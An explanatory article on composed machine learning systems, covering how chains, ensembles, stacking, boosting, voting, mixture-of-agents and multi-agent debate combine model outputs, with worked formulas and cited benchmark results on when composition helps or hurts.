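# Composed machine learning systems: how models that feed on each other's outputs behave, and how to place them on a scale of intelligence

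## What composed machine learning systems are

A composed machine learning system feeds the output of at least one learned model into another model, or into the same model on a later call. A simple example is a program that transcribes speech with one model and translates the text with another. A more complex example is a coding tool that uses one model to plan a change to a program, several others to write parts of it, and another to review the result. Engineers build such systems because they can often do things that no single model in them does well. But a system can also do worse than its best model, and people mean several different things when they claim that a system beats its parts. If narrow models can be far more capable together than any of them is alone, then tests of single models miss part of what AI can do.

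### Models, tokens and calls

*AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defines an AI model as a set of rules that take inputs of a specified form and produce outputs of a specified form. A model is therefore a function *f* that takes an input *x* and returns *f(x)*. A spam filter, for example, takes an email and returns the probability that it is spam. In a learned model, the rules consist of numbers called parameters, which a training process has adjusted to fit examples. Many models also involve chance, so the same input can give different outputs, but we can still treat such a model as a function if we count the random draw as another input.

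One model can feed another only if its output has a form that the other accepts. A translation model, for example, can't use the probability that a spam filter produces. Language models removed much of this obstacle. A language model takes in text and produces whole passages by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Because its input and output are both text, almost any language model can work on what another one produced.

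The unit of prediction is the token, which is a word or a fragment of a word. The context window is the largest number of tokens that a model can process at once. Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model from November 2026, has a context window of 1 million tokens, according to International Business Times' *Google Launches Gemini 4 Carbon, Its 'Strongest Model' Yet, With Swarm Tool*. A document outside the window can influence the response only if training on it changed the model's parameters.

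A call means one input and the complete response to it. Even within a single call, a language model works on its own output, since it adds each token it produces to the text it uses to predict the next. Only passing output from one call to another counts as composition here, because if feedback within a call also counted, every chatbot would be a composed system and the term would be useless.

### Ways of joining models

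A program that answers questions about a company's files can have three parts. A retriever finds relevant documents, a writer drafts an answer from them, and a checker compares the draft with the documents and either accepts it or sends it back with an objection. The pipeline of retriever and writer is usually called retrieval-augmented generation, and *Compass* (2026) uses it as an example of how engineers combine models with ordinary software. Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, mention adding a second language model that checks the answer against the retrieved passages as one way to improve such a pipeline.

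The retriever and the writer form a chain, in which each part works on the previous part's output. If *f* comes first and *g* second, the chain computes *g(f(x))*. Real chains usually pass along a little more than this formula shows. The writer needs the question *q* as well as the documents *r(q)*, so it computes *w(q, r(q))*. The writer works only from these inputs, so if the retriever misses the one relevant memo, the writer can't use it.

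In an ensemble, several models work side by side on the same input and a rule combines their outputs, *a(f₁(x), …, fₙ(x))*, where *a* might be an average or a majority vote. The company could run three writers on the same documents and keep whichever answer at least two of them give. The writers can be copies of one language model, and *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes it as common practice to give many such copies different prompts or tools and aggregate their outputs. Stacking replaces the fixed rule *a* with another model, which learns from past cases how much weight to give each writer's draft on each kind of question.

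A composed system can also be part of a larger one, and the result is a nested system. For example, a program that compiles long reports might call the entire retriever-writer-checker system once for every section. The report program treats that system as a single function that takes a question and returns an answer, so what counts as a part depends on the level of description. Google's *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) uses "nested" differently, to describe optimisation problems nested inside a single model and its training.

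The checker adds a loop, in which a system's output returns to it as input. When the checker *c* rejects *yₜ*, the draft from round *t*, the writer *w* gets both the draft and the objection. The next draft is *yₜ₊₁ = w(q, d, yₜ, c(q, d, yₜ))*, where *d* is the documents. The loop needs a stopping rule because the checker may never accept a draft.

*Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026) describes a system similar to this example that writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. A cheap model, the library scout, surveys the existing library of proved results and writes a memo on a feasible route. A stronger, more expensive model then writes the proof from the memo, so the expensive model runs only once there is a workable plan. A reviewer flags problems and a fixer patches them until the reviewer accepts the proof or five rounds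 have passed. The system can also assign independent subtasks to several workers at once and merge the results.

### Where an output can go

An output can go to the user as an answer, and it can also be used in three other ways. It can become another part's input, as when the retriever's documents go to the writer. It can feed the system's own next step, as when a rejected draft returns to the writer that produced it. It can also become training data. For example, the company might save every answer that the checker accepted and train next year's writer on them.

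These destinations differ mainly in how long a mistake lasts. An irrelevant document that reaches the writer may spoil one answer, and a wrong claim that keeps circulating between writer and checker may spoil the rest of that run, but neither changes the models. Training does change a model's parameters, so a wrong answer in the training data can affect every answer the new writer gives, even to unrelated questions.

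Memory files are an intermediate case. Some coding tools save notes from one session and load them into the next. Like training data, the notes outlast the run, but they act only as input, and deleting the file removes their direct influence. It therefore makes sense to treat them as input to a next step that comes much later.

### Agents, harnesses and orchestrators

An agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. The model outputs a request, such as to run a program or search the web. Software called the harness carries out the request and adds the result to the model's next input, and the loop repeats until the task is done. The harness also supplies the model with context, memory and tools, and determines what happens to its outputs. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) studied the source code of eleven coding agents and describes an agent as a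 model plus a harness. The smallest harness in the study, mini-SWE-agent, has about 100 lines of code, with one loop, one tool and a growing list of messages. The largest systems are products with permission systems, plugins and long-term memory. Changing the harness can change how well the same model scores on a test.

Even a lone agent is a composed system under the definition at the start, because the model's output on one call shapes its input on the next. Composition is easier to see in a system with an orchestrator, the part that splits a task, assigns the pieces and assembles the results.

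*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version. At each step, the orchestrator takes the current state of the work and chooses an action, which can be to create a sub-agent. It must then specify the sub-agent's role, its underlying model, the tools it may use, and the context or subtask prompt it receives. A budget limits the steps, the number of agents, the time or the money. Here a model outputs the plan for joining the models, whereas in the company's retriever-writer-checker system the parts are fixed in advance and ordinary code calls them in the same order every time.

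That plan can matter a good deal. Gao and colleagues tested ten models as orchestrators, gave them all the same pool of models to use as sub-agents, and barred the orchestrators from using tools or answering by themselves. Their average scores across eight kinds of task ranged from about 25 to 50 out of 100. The orchestrators were generally worse at integrating the sub-agents' results than at splitting the task or assigning the pieces, although this finding relies on grading by a language model.

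Usage of "orchestrator" varies. Barbaste and colleagues reserve the term for a layer above complete harnesses, such as Databricks' Omnigent, which coordinates eleven coding agents from different vendors and does no editing itself. The job is essentially the same, but at a higher level.

### Compound AI systems

The best-known name for these designs, "compound AI system", comes from a February 2024 post on the Berkeley AI research blog. Zaharia and colleagues defined it there as a system that "tackles AI tasks using multiple interacting components", which may include several calls to models, retrievers or external tools. They contrasted it with an AI model, which is just a statistical model, such as one that predicts the next token. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) adds an emphasis on explicit control logic, meaning whatever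 determines which component handles an input, what context that component gets and how the system combines the intermediate results.

"Compound" is a wider term than "composed". If the company's retriever were a plain keyword search with nothing learned in it, and there were no checker, the search and one call to the writer would still form a compound system. It would not be composed, because no model would be working on a model's output. Adding the checker would make it composed as well, because the checker works on the writer's output.

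The other boundary, between a composed system and one complicated model, is harder to draw. A transformer, the usual architecture of language models, consists of many layers that pass numbers to each other, which sounds rather like a chain. Schiestle and Imbrie count a system as one model if a single training process sets all its parameters together. They apply this rule to "mixture-of-experts" models, in which only some blocks of the network, called experts, are active for any given input. Such a network is one model if the component that selects the experts trains together with them, whereas a separate component choosing among separately trained models makes a compound system.

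Engineers can also merge the models in a composed system into one. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had one network to propose moves and another to evaluate positions. In 2017, AlphaGo Zero used a single network for both tasks and beat its predecessor by 100 games to none. The merger can't explain the whole improvement, because AlphaGo Zero also learned entirely by playing against itself, without records of human games.

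Composition was already widespread when Zaharia and colleagues wrote. They cited a finding from the software company Databricks that 60% of language model applications used some form of retrieval-augmented generation and 30% used chains of several steps. By 2026, nine of the eleven leading coding tools that Barbaste and colleagues studied could run several agents on one task, one of them only through an extension. In Anthropic's Claude Code, sub-agents could create their own sub-agents, which makes it a nested system. These eleven tools aren't a representative sample of AI products, and coding may well be unusually suited to using several agents.

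The Chinese company Moonshot also uses this pattern in its Kimi models. According to company figures cited in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), K2.5 can use up to 100 sub-agents and 1,500 coordinated steps, and K2.6 up to 300 sub-agents and 4,000 steps. Moonshot trained the K2.5 orchestrator for its role by reinforcement learning, scoring its attempts and adjusting its parameters accordingly.

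*AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) presents a Google system for mathematics with three levels. A project coordinator talks with the user and sets up parallel lines of work. A second-level coordinator runs each line and can call on sub-agents to search the literature, write code or attempt proofs. Several reviewer agents then check the resulting report repeatedly until they all approve it or the second-level coordinator gives up and passes the problem to the project coordinator. The models are standard commercial ones with no special training for their roles.

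### Four senses of "more capable than its parts"

A claim that a composed system is more capable than its parts can mean any of the following:

1. It does better than the average part.
2. It does better than the best part.
3. It does better than the best part at equal cost, when both may use the same compute, tokens or money.
4. It can do something that no part does at any budget tried.

Psychologists who study human groups have names for the two weakest claims. In *Too close or too far hurts*, Meslec and Curseu call it weak synergy when a group outperforms its average member and strong synergy when it outperforms its best one. The difference matters in practice. If three writers answer 60%, 70% and 80% of questions correctly and their ensemble answers 75%, the ensemble beats the 70% average, but the company would do better to use only the best writer.

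The "best part" of a system can mean the model with the highest overall score or whichever model does best on each question. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) used the second meaning on standard AI benchmarks. It reported that teams of four models, which discussed problems and then voted, fell short of their best member by 6.3% to 41.1% on those benchmarks. If two models each get six questions out of ten right, with only two of those questions in common, the best member by this standard scores ten, though neither model scores above six. A team of the two that scores eight falls short of the standard but still beats both of its members. The result therefore shows that the teams failed to use some of the knowledge they had, but not that they lost to any single model.

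Both comparisons also assume that each part can attempt the whole task. This is true for an ensemble of writers but not for the retriever, which returns documents rather than answers, so an average over the retriever, writer and checker is meaningless. For chains and loops, it usually makes sense to compare the system with its strongest model working alone.

Many impressive comparisons become unclear once you consider how much computation each system used. When Google launched its first Gemini model, it reported 90.04% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test across many subjects, against 86.4% for OpenAI's GPT-4. As Zaharia and colleagues point out, the Gemini figure came from a procedure that called the model 32 times per question. With the same simple prompting that GPT-4 had, Gemini scored 83.7%, lower than GPT-4. The procedure clearly helped Gemini, but the comparison doesn't show how GPT-4 would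 have scored with 32 calls.

The strongest claim is that a system has an ability that none of its parts has at any budget tried. This is easy to satisfy when the parts do different jobs. For example, the company's writer model can't accurately report a memo written after its training ended, however many attempts it gets, but it can with a retriever. The claim is much more surprising when the parts are copies of one model with the same information and tools. In either case, a part that fails at every budget researchers have tested might still succeed at a larger one.

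Results from Google's mathematical system partly support the claims that a composed system can outperform its best part and that it can have abilities its parts lack. The research institute Epoch AI tested the system on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and it solved 23 of 48, or 48%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model behind many of its agents, scored 19%. Gemini 3.1 Pro was not necessarily the best part, however, because the system could also call Gemini Deep Think, a separate reasoning system, to write proofs. Zheng and colleagues report that the composed system outscored a single call to either one on an internal set of 100 problems. Neither comparison used equal computing resources. Epoch's usual set-up limits the number of tokens, while the composed system had no such limit and up to 48 hours per problem. In Epoch's test, it also solved three problems that no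 previously evaluated system had solved, and failed on two that others had solved. Those three successes may reflect an ability that the parts lack, but establishing this would require running the single models with comparable time, tokens and tools.

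## Combining the outputs of models that work in parallel

The simplest way to use several models together is to give them the same input and combine their outputs. Google's Gemini result on MMLU came from a system like this, which took the most common of 32 answers. No model receives the others' outputs, so the system can gain only from differences between them. The gain depends mostly on whether the models fail on the same inputs.

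### Majority voting

Suppose three writer models each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, meaning that one writer's mistake makes the others no more or less likely to be wrong. The majority is right if all three writers are right, which has a probability of 0.7³ = 34.3%, or if exactly two are. Any one of the three could be the writer that is wrong, so the second case has a probability of 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. In total, the majority is right 78.4% of the time. With five writers, this rises to 83.7%.

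If an odd number *n* of independent voters are each right with probability *p*, the majority is right with probability *P(n) = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*. The sum runs over every *k* greater than *n*/2, and *C(n, k)* is the number of ways to choose which *k* voters are right. If *p* is above 50%, *P(n)* approaches 100% as *n* grows. The Marquis de Condorcet published this result in 1785, with juries and assemblies in mind.

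By the same formula, voting lowers accuracy when the voters are usually wrong, because it amplifies whichever answer they already favour. If five voters are each right 40% of the time, their majority is right only 31.7% of the time, and with enough such voters the majority is almost never right.

When there are more than two possible answers, a vote can find the correct one even if each voter has less than a 50% chance of choosing it, as long as each wrong answer is less likely. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) prove in *Debate or Vote* that the most common answer is then almost certain to be correct once there are enough voters. With four options and a ten-percentage-point lead for the correct one, their guarantee applies only above 400 voters, although a vote is usually right with far fewer.

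### When more calls make a vote worse

Real tests contain both questions a model is likely to get right and questions it is likely to get wrong. For example, a model might have an 85% chance of being right on half the questions in a yes-or-no test and a 40% chance on the other half. The table shows what happens when we call the model several times per question and take the majority answer.

| Calls per question | Questions at 85% | Questions at 40% | Whole test |
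|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85.0% | 40.0% | 62.5% |
| 3 | 93.9% | 35.2% | 64.6% |
| 5 | 97.3% | 31.7% | 64.5% |
| 9 | 99.4% | 26.7% | 63.0% |
| Limit | 100% | 0% | 50% |

The score rises and then falls because accuracy on the easy questions levels off before accuracy on the hard ones stops falling. Two extra votes can change the outcome only if the existing majority was a single vote. Going from *K* calls to *K* + 2 therefore changes the accuracy on a question by *C(K, (K+1)/2) × [p(1 − p)]⁽ᴷ⁺¹⁾ᐟ² × (2p − 1)*. The term *p(1 − p)* is 0.1275 for the easy questions and 0.24 for the hard ones, so the gains shrink much faster than the losses as the exponent grows. Going from one call to three raises accuracy by 8.9 points on the easy questions and lowers it by 4.8 on the hard ones. Going from three to five raises it by 3.41 points on the easy questions and lowers it by 3.46 on the hard ones.

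Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, used this reasoning to explain a pattern from their experiments. They gave GPT-3.5 multiple-choice questions from four datasets and tried two designs. One took the most common answer. The other asked a language model to judge each answer, discarded those it judged wrong, and took the most common of the rest. On AVeriTeC, a set of 500 claims to fact-check, both designs improved at first and then got worse as the number of calls rose from 2 to 1,000. On high-school physics questions from MMLU, plain voting also improved and then got worse, while the filtered version got worse and then improved.

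Results on individual questions matched the theory's predictions. On one AVeriTeC claim, a single call gave the correct verdict 67% of the time, so more calls made the vote more reliable. On another, a single call gave the correct verdict 34% of the time and the same wrong verdict 56% of the time, so with enough calls the vote was always wrong.

Chen and colleagues also derived a formula for the best number of calls when a test contains two kinds of yes-or-no question. For the test in the table, it gives about four, which fits the nearly equal scores for three and five calls. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models would easily answer many of the questions that were hard for it. But any model will show the same pattern on a test with enough questions where its most common answer is wrong.

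### Averages and disagreement

For numerical predictions, it usually makes more sense to average than to vote. Krogh and Vedelsby (1994), in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, gave an exact formula for how much disagreement helps an average. Suppose the true value is 10 and two models predict 8 and 13. Their squared errors are 4 and 9, which average 6.5. The average prediction is 10.5, with a squared error of only 0.25. The difference of 6.25 is exactly the average squared distance of the two predictions from their mean, since each is 2.5 away. Krogh and Vedelsby call this quantity the ambiguity. Their result is

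ensemble error = average error of the members − ambiguity.

This holds because each member's error is the ensemble's error plus the difference between the member's output and the ensemble's. Squaring that sum gives the two squares and a cross term. When we average over the members, the cross terms cancel, because differences from a mean add up to zero. The formula also holds for weighted averages if the weights are positive and sum to one.

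Ambiguity can't be negative, so the average's squared error is never larger than the mean squared error of its members. It can still be larger than the best member's. If the two models had predicted 12 and 13, their errors would again have been 4 and 9, but the average of 12.5 would have had an error of 6.25, worse than the first model alone. Both predictions are too high, so there is little disagreement to subtract. In the terms of the previous section, the formula guarantees only an improvement over the average part, and there is no improvement if the members are identical.

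We can measure ambiguity without knowing any correct answers, because it depends only on the predictions. Krogh and Vedelsby used this to choose training data. They trained five small neural networks on a simple function, and each time they added a training example, they chose the one out of 800 random inputs on which the networks disagreed most. The resulting ensemble had a clearly lower error than one trained on randomly chosen examples.

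Creating disagreement on purpose is harder, because it can make the individual models worse. When Krogh and Vedelsby withheld a different 40 of the 200 training examples from each network, the networks disagreed more, but each had less data to learn from. The ensemble's error was about the same as when every network was trained on all 200.

### Correlated errors

Suppose three models each fail on three questions out of ten. If they all fail on the same three, a majority vote gets seven right, which is no better than one model alone. If no two fail on the same question, the vote gets all ten right. If their errors are independent, the vote gets 7.84 right on average.

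Errors are already correlated in the test with easy and hard questions. The calls are independent on any given question but not over the whole test, because one wrong answer suggests that the question is hard and that the other calls will probably fail too. If we treated every call as an independent voter with 62.5% accuracy, we would predict an accuracy of 68.4% for three calls and close to 100% for a very large number, when the actual accuracies are 64.6% and 50%. A correlation of only about 0.22 between calls causes this difference.

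For averages, we can calculate the cost of correlation directly. Suppose that *n* predictions have errors that average zero, each with variance *σ²*, and that any two errors have correlation *ρ*. The variance of their sum contains *n* terms of *σ²* and *n(n − 1)* terms of *ρσ²*. Dividing by *n²* gives the variance of the average:

*σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/n]*

Adding models shrinks the second term towards zero but leaves *ρσ²* unchanged. If the correlation is 0.2, no number of models can bring the variance below a fifth of a single model's.

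For language models, the floor may be much higher. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, averaging three models with that correlation removes only about 15% of the variance. The paper puts the usual correlation between human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3, and at 0.2, averaging three people's forecasts would remove 53%. The comparison is rough, because the human figure comes from earlier research. Some correlation is also unavoidable, since no forecaster can predict the random part of an event and every forecast misses it in the same direction.

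*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using over 350 models. On one public leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 four-option questions, two models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time when both were wrong, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another, with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

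This doesn't show that the models learned their mistakes from the same sources. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and even students who had never met would agree on them more often than chance. The cause doesn't matter for a vote, though, because a shared wrong answer gets votes either way.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common. Kim and colleagues also found that more accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even across companies and architectures. If this trend continues, combining the best models from different developers will correct a smaller and smaller share of their errors, though the models will also make fewer errors.

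### Stacking

A simple vote gives every part the same weight, even if one is usually wrong or two are near-copies of each other. Krogh and Vedelsby showed that the best weight for a member can be zero if it is poor enough, or too similar to the rest. Stacking finds a combination rule by training another model, the combiner, on the outputs of the first ones. Wolpert (1992), in *Stacked Generalization*, introduced it with the following procedure:

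1. Remove one example from the training data and train each model on the rest.
2. Give each model the removed example's input, and record their guesses together with the correct answer.
3. Repeat this for every example. The recorded guesses and correct answers form a new training set, on which the combiner trains.
4. Retrain the original models on all the data. For a new input, pass their guesses to the combiner, whose output is the final answer.

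The combiner must learn from the models' predictions on examples left out of their training data. One model might memorise its training data and guess at random on anything else, while another learns a real pattern and is right 85% of the time on both old and new inputs. The memoriser is always right on the training data, so a combiner trained on those outputs would learn to rely on it completely and would do no better than chance on new inputs. Training on the left-out examples lets the combiner weigh each model by its performance on unfamiliar inputs.

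Removing one example at a time means retraining every model once per example. If training is slow, we can remove larger blocks instead.

A common alternative to stacking is to use only the model that does best on held-out examples. Wolpert showed that this is a special case of stacking in which the combiner gives all the weight to one model. A more flexible combiner can learn, for example, that one model is reliable only when it predicts a high number. Stacking beat the separate models in Wolpert's test on converting English text to speech sounds. He added that no method of this kind can guarantee an improvement, because a finite set of examples never fully determines the right answers for other inputs.

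The quality of the combined output also depends on what the models pass on. *Issues in Stacked Generalization* tested combinations of three types of learning algorithm and got the best results when the combiner received each model's confidence as well as its prediction. A vote discards confidence, so a prediction made with 51% confidence counts as much as a nearly certain one.

### Boosting

Stacking learns how to combine existing models without changing them. Boosting trains each new model to do well where the earlier ones fail. Robert Schapire showed in *The Strength of Weak Learnability* (1990) that a training method that does only slightly better than a coin flip can, in principle, produce an ensemble as accurate as we like.

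His construction uses three models that classify examples into two categories. The first trains on ordinary examples. The second trains on a selection in which the first model is right exactly half the time, so copying the first would be no better than guessing. The third trains only on examples where the first two disagree, and the three then vote. If each model has an error rate of at most *ε* on the kind of examples it trains on, the vote has an error rate of at most 3*ε*² − 2*ε*³.

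Three independent voters would have this same error rate. Boosting therefore gets the benefit of independence by choosing the training data, without relying on the models to differ on their own. With three models, an error rate of 40% falls to 35.2%. Combining three of these trios in the same way lowers the error to 28.4%, and another round, which brings the total to 27 models, lowers it to 19.7%.

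The theorem assumes that the training method beats a coin flip by some minimum margin on every selection of examples, including one with only the hardest. It also assumes that the labels are correct and that there are enough examples to choose from. Wrong labels are a problem because the construction focuses later models on examples that earlier ones got wrong, and these will include mislabelled examples.

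Repeated calls to a fixed language model don't meet these conditions. In the test with easy and hard questions, the hard half is a selection on which the model does worse than a coin flip, and calling it again doesn't train it to do better. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that combining many mediocre calls will produce a good answer.

### Coverage and selection

A vote can fail when the correct answer is rare, even if some attempts produce it. It therefore helps to distinguish coverage, the share of problems for which at least one attempt is right, from selection, the task of picking out that attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one of *k* succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. For a problem that a model solves 1% of the time, 100 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success. A majority vote would still almost certainly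 fail if the other attempts favoured one wrong answer.

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how coverage, the share of problems solved by at least one attempt, grows as a model makes up to 10,000 attempts per problem. Gemma-2B, a very small model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems with one attempt and 7.1% with 10,000. On many tasks, coverage roughly followed the curve exp(*akᵇ*), where *k* is the number of attempts and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data.

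SWE-bench Lite is a collection of real software bugs and feature requests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of them with one attempt at each and 56% with 250, while the best system at the time solved 43% with one. In the 250-attempt result, a problem counted as solved if any attempt passed the project's tests, so a programmer would need tests as good as those to get the same benefit in practice. For 11.3% of the problems, even those tests could give different results for the same code on different runs.

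The gap between generating correct answers and selecting them was clearest on mathematics problems without an automatic checker. On problems from MATH, a competition-level test, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.44% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues tried to select the correct answers by majority vote, by the score of a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and by a vote weighted by those scores. With the best of these methods, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.50% to 41.41%.

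Some of this coverage could have been luck, since a wrong argument can end in the right number. Brown and colleagues checked the reasoning behind 105 correct answers by hand, on an easier set of school-level problems, and found it valid in over 90% of them. A better verifier would therefore have had validly reasoned solutions to choose from, at least on those problems.

Proof checkers and good software tests solve the selection problem for the tasks they cover, so systems like the one for tensor network proofs in the previous section can benefit from many attempts. For other tasks, a common substitute is to have another language model judge the answers, but this reintroduces the problem of correlated errors. Kim and colleagues found that a model grading others overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that match its own. The effect was especially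 strong for models from the same company.

Recent proposals try to make better use of the attempts. *When Does Delegation Beat Majority?* (2026) compares the reasoning text of a model's attempts as well as their final answers, which distinguishes attempts that reach the same answer by different arguments. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examines when a system should overrule the majority. Overruling it would help on the hard questions where voting fails, but only if the system can recognise those questions without knowing the answers.

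### Mixing different language models

Combining models from different developers seems natural if disagreement helps. In *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) arranged several language models in layers. Each model after the first layer writes its answer using all the answers from the layer before. With only open-source models, the system scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2.0, against 57.5% for OpenAI's GPT-4 Omni. The score is based on how often a version of GPT-4 picks the system's response over a reference answer, so it doesn't directly measure correctness.

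*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the variety of models explained the improvement. It compared a two-layer mixture of six models with Self-MoA, which takes six answers from the best model and has the same final model combine them. The best model alone scored 53.1%, the mixture 59.1% and Self-MoA 65.7%. Combining answers therefore helped in both cases, but it helped less when the answers came from different models.

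The likely reason is that the other five models were weaker, scoring between 25.4% and 43.9%. Replacing a strong member with a weak one adds disagreement but also raises the average error, so the ensemble improves only if the benefit of the disagreement is larger than the harm from the error. Li and colleagues tested this on more than 70 combinations of three smaller models, measuring the average accuracy of the members and the variety of their answers. On tests of general knowledge, code and mathematics, both were associated with better results, but the association was stronger for accuracy. On the code test, an increase of one standard deviation in accuracy was associated with a gain of 4.5 points, compared with 1.4 points for the same increase in variety.

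A mixture could even score lower than one of its own members. A specialised coding model scored 49.5% on the code test alone, while the best of 13 mixtures that included other models scored 47.0%. The model that combined the answers was itself weak at coding, which probably contributed to the lower score.

Self-MoA had an advantage in these tests because Li and colleagues chose the best model for each subject in advance. When they pooled the three subjects and used the model with the best overall average for every question, two of the mixtures scored higher than Self-MoA, at 60.04% and 59.86% against 59.69%. These margins are too small to prove much. In another experiment, they added a second model after 30 answers from the first. Accuracy rose by about 2 points when the second model was about as good as the first, and fell by more than 1.5 points when it was 5% worse.

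So mixing models can help, but only if they are similar in quality or are specialists whose strengths the system can identify. The models in this dispute date from 2024 or earlier. Today's leading models may be closer in quality than the six that Li and colleagues mixed, but they may also be less varied if Kim and colleagues are right about accurate models.

### Debate

In multi-agent debate, several agents answer a question, then read each other's answers and revise their own for one or more rounds, after which the system usually takes a vote. Of the designs so far, only Mixture-of-Agents also lets the parts respond to each other before the system combines their answers. Debate could help if an agent recognises a good argument it had missed, but it could hurt if an agent gives up a correct answer because the others disagree.

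Choi and colleagues compared debate with a simple vote on seven benchmarks, using five copies of one model in each case. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one copy averaged 72.1%, the best version of debate 73.8%, and a vote on the initial answers 76.9%. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. Voting also used fewer model calls, since a vote among five agents takes five calls and two rounds of debate take 15.

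The largest difference was on arithmetic, where a vote among the Qwen copies was right 99% of the time. After two rounds of debate, in which every agent read every other agent's answer, the vote was right only 76% of the time, below a single copy's 81%. On medical questions, however, debate beat voting alone by one or two points among the Qwen copies, though not among the Llama copies. When the Qwen agents were told to act as a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician and a programmer, the best version of debate again beat voting alone by about two points.

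Choi and colleagues explain the overall pattern with a model of how agents change their minds. Each agent's belief is a set of counts, one for each possible answer, and the agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to that answer's count. When it reads another agent's answer, it adds one to the count for that answer. Suppose all agents start with a count of 6 for the correct answer and 4 for the wrong one, a belief of 60%. An agent that reads five answers can expect three to be correct, so on average its counts become 9 and 6, and its belief stays at 60%.

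The agents' belief in the correct answer is a martingale, which means that its expected next value always equals its current value. Individual debates may drift towards the truth or away from it, but on average the belief doesn't change. The theorem requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents it reads, as it does for identical copies that all read each other.

Debate can then make the vote less accurate even if it leaves the accuracy of the average agent unchanged. Voting helps at the start because the agents' errors are independent for any given question. As the agents copy each other's answers, their errors become correlated. If all five end up agreeing, their vote is right only as often as the average agent.

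The main weakness of this model is that its agents count answers without judging the arguments for them. An agent that can tell a valid proof from an invalid one should give the valid one more weight, which would raise the expected belief in the correct answer. Choi and colleagues showed how much this could matter by using the known answers to stop agents from abandoning a correct answer once they had given it. On formal logic, accuracy after five rounds of debate rose from 50% to 68%. Two realistic versions, which nudged agents towards the majority answer, raised average accuracy overall after two rounds from 73% to about 76%, still slightly below the simple vote.

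Work from 2026 mostly looks for conditions under which debate does better than this. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) compares the result of Choi and colleagues with a 2025 theorem by Hu and colleagues, which shows that debate can beat the initial majority vote under different assumptions. The two theorems are compatible because they describe agents that update in different ways. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) keeps the counting model but starts with more varied answers, which raises the chance of success from the outset, and gives more weight to confident answers, which makes the expected belief in the correct answer increase from round to round. The second change works only if the agents tend to be more confident when they are right, and it would make results worse on questions where they are confidently wrong.

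The gains reported so far can be small. In *HCP-MAD* (2026), a system that used debate followed by a weighted vote scored 54.04% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while a plain majority vote among independent agents scored 52.53%. These percentages are consistent with a test on the 198 questions in GPQA's hardest subset, which would make the difference three questions.

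## How errors travel through a chain of models

When one member of an ensemble gives a wrong answer, the others can outvote it. In a chain, the next model takes the wrong answer as its input. A long chain of accurate models can therefore be very unreliable, unless later models correct the mistakes or the designers add checks to catch them.

### When every step must succeed

Suppose a task takes 100 steps and a model gets each step right 99% of the time. If its errors are independent and any error ruins the result, the chance of success is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 36.6%. In general, *s* steps with accuracy *p* succeed with probability *pˢ*. For 1,000 steps at 99%, the chance of success is about one in 23,000.

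A small gain in accuracy lets a model complete much longer tasks. With a 1% error rate per step, the chance of success falls to half after 69 steps. With a 0.1% error rate, that takes 693 steps. A 50% chance of completing a million steps would require an error rate of about one in 1.4 million.

*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tested language models on tasks of increasing length, with explicit instructions for solving them in the prompt. One was a version of the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. As the tasks got longer, accuracy declined in a way that fitted a theory in which small random errors accumulate. Since the prompt gave the models the method, this suggests that the failures came from slips in carrying it out.

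Real chains often violate the assumptions behind the formula *pˢ*. A later part may repair a mistake or turn it into several, and a check may catch a mistake in time for another attempt.

### Errors that fade, spread or get caught

If the company's retriever returns four useful documents and one irrelevant one, the writer may ignore the irrelevant one and so repair the retriever's error. Suppose that each step has a 1% chance of spoiling correct work and a 20% chance of repairing wrong work. As the chain gets longer, the share of correct work settles at 20/21, or 95.2%, where each step spoils as much work as it repairs. Without repairs, the share would fall to 36.6% after 100 steps.

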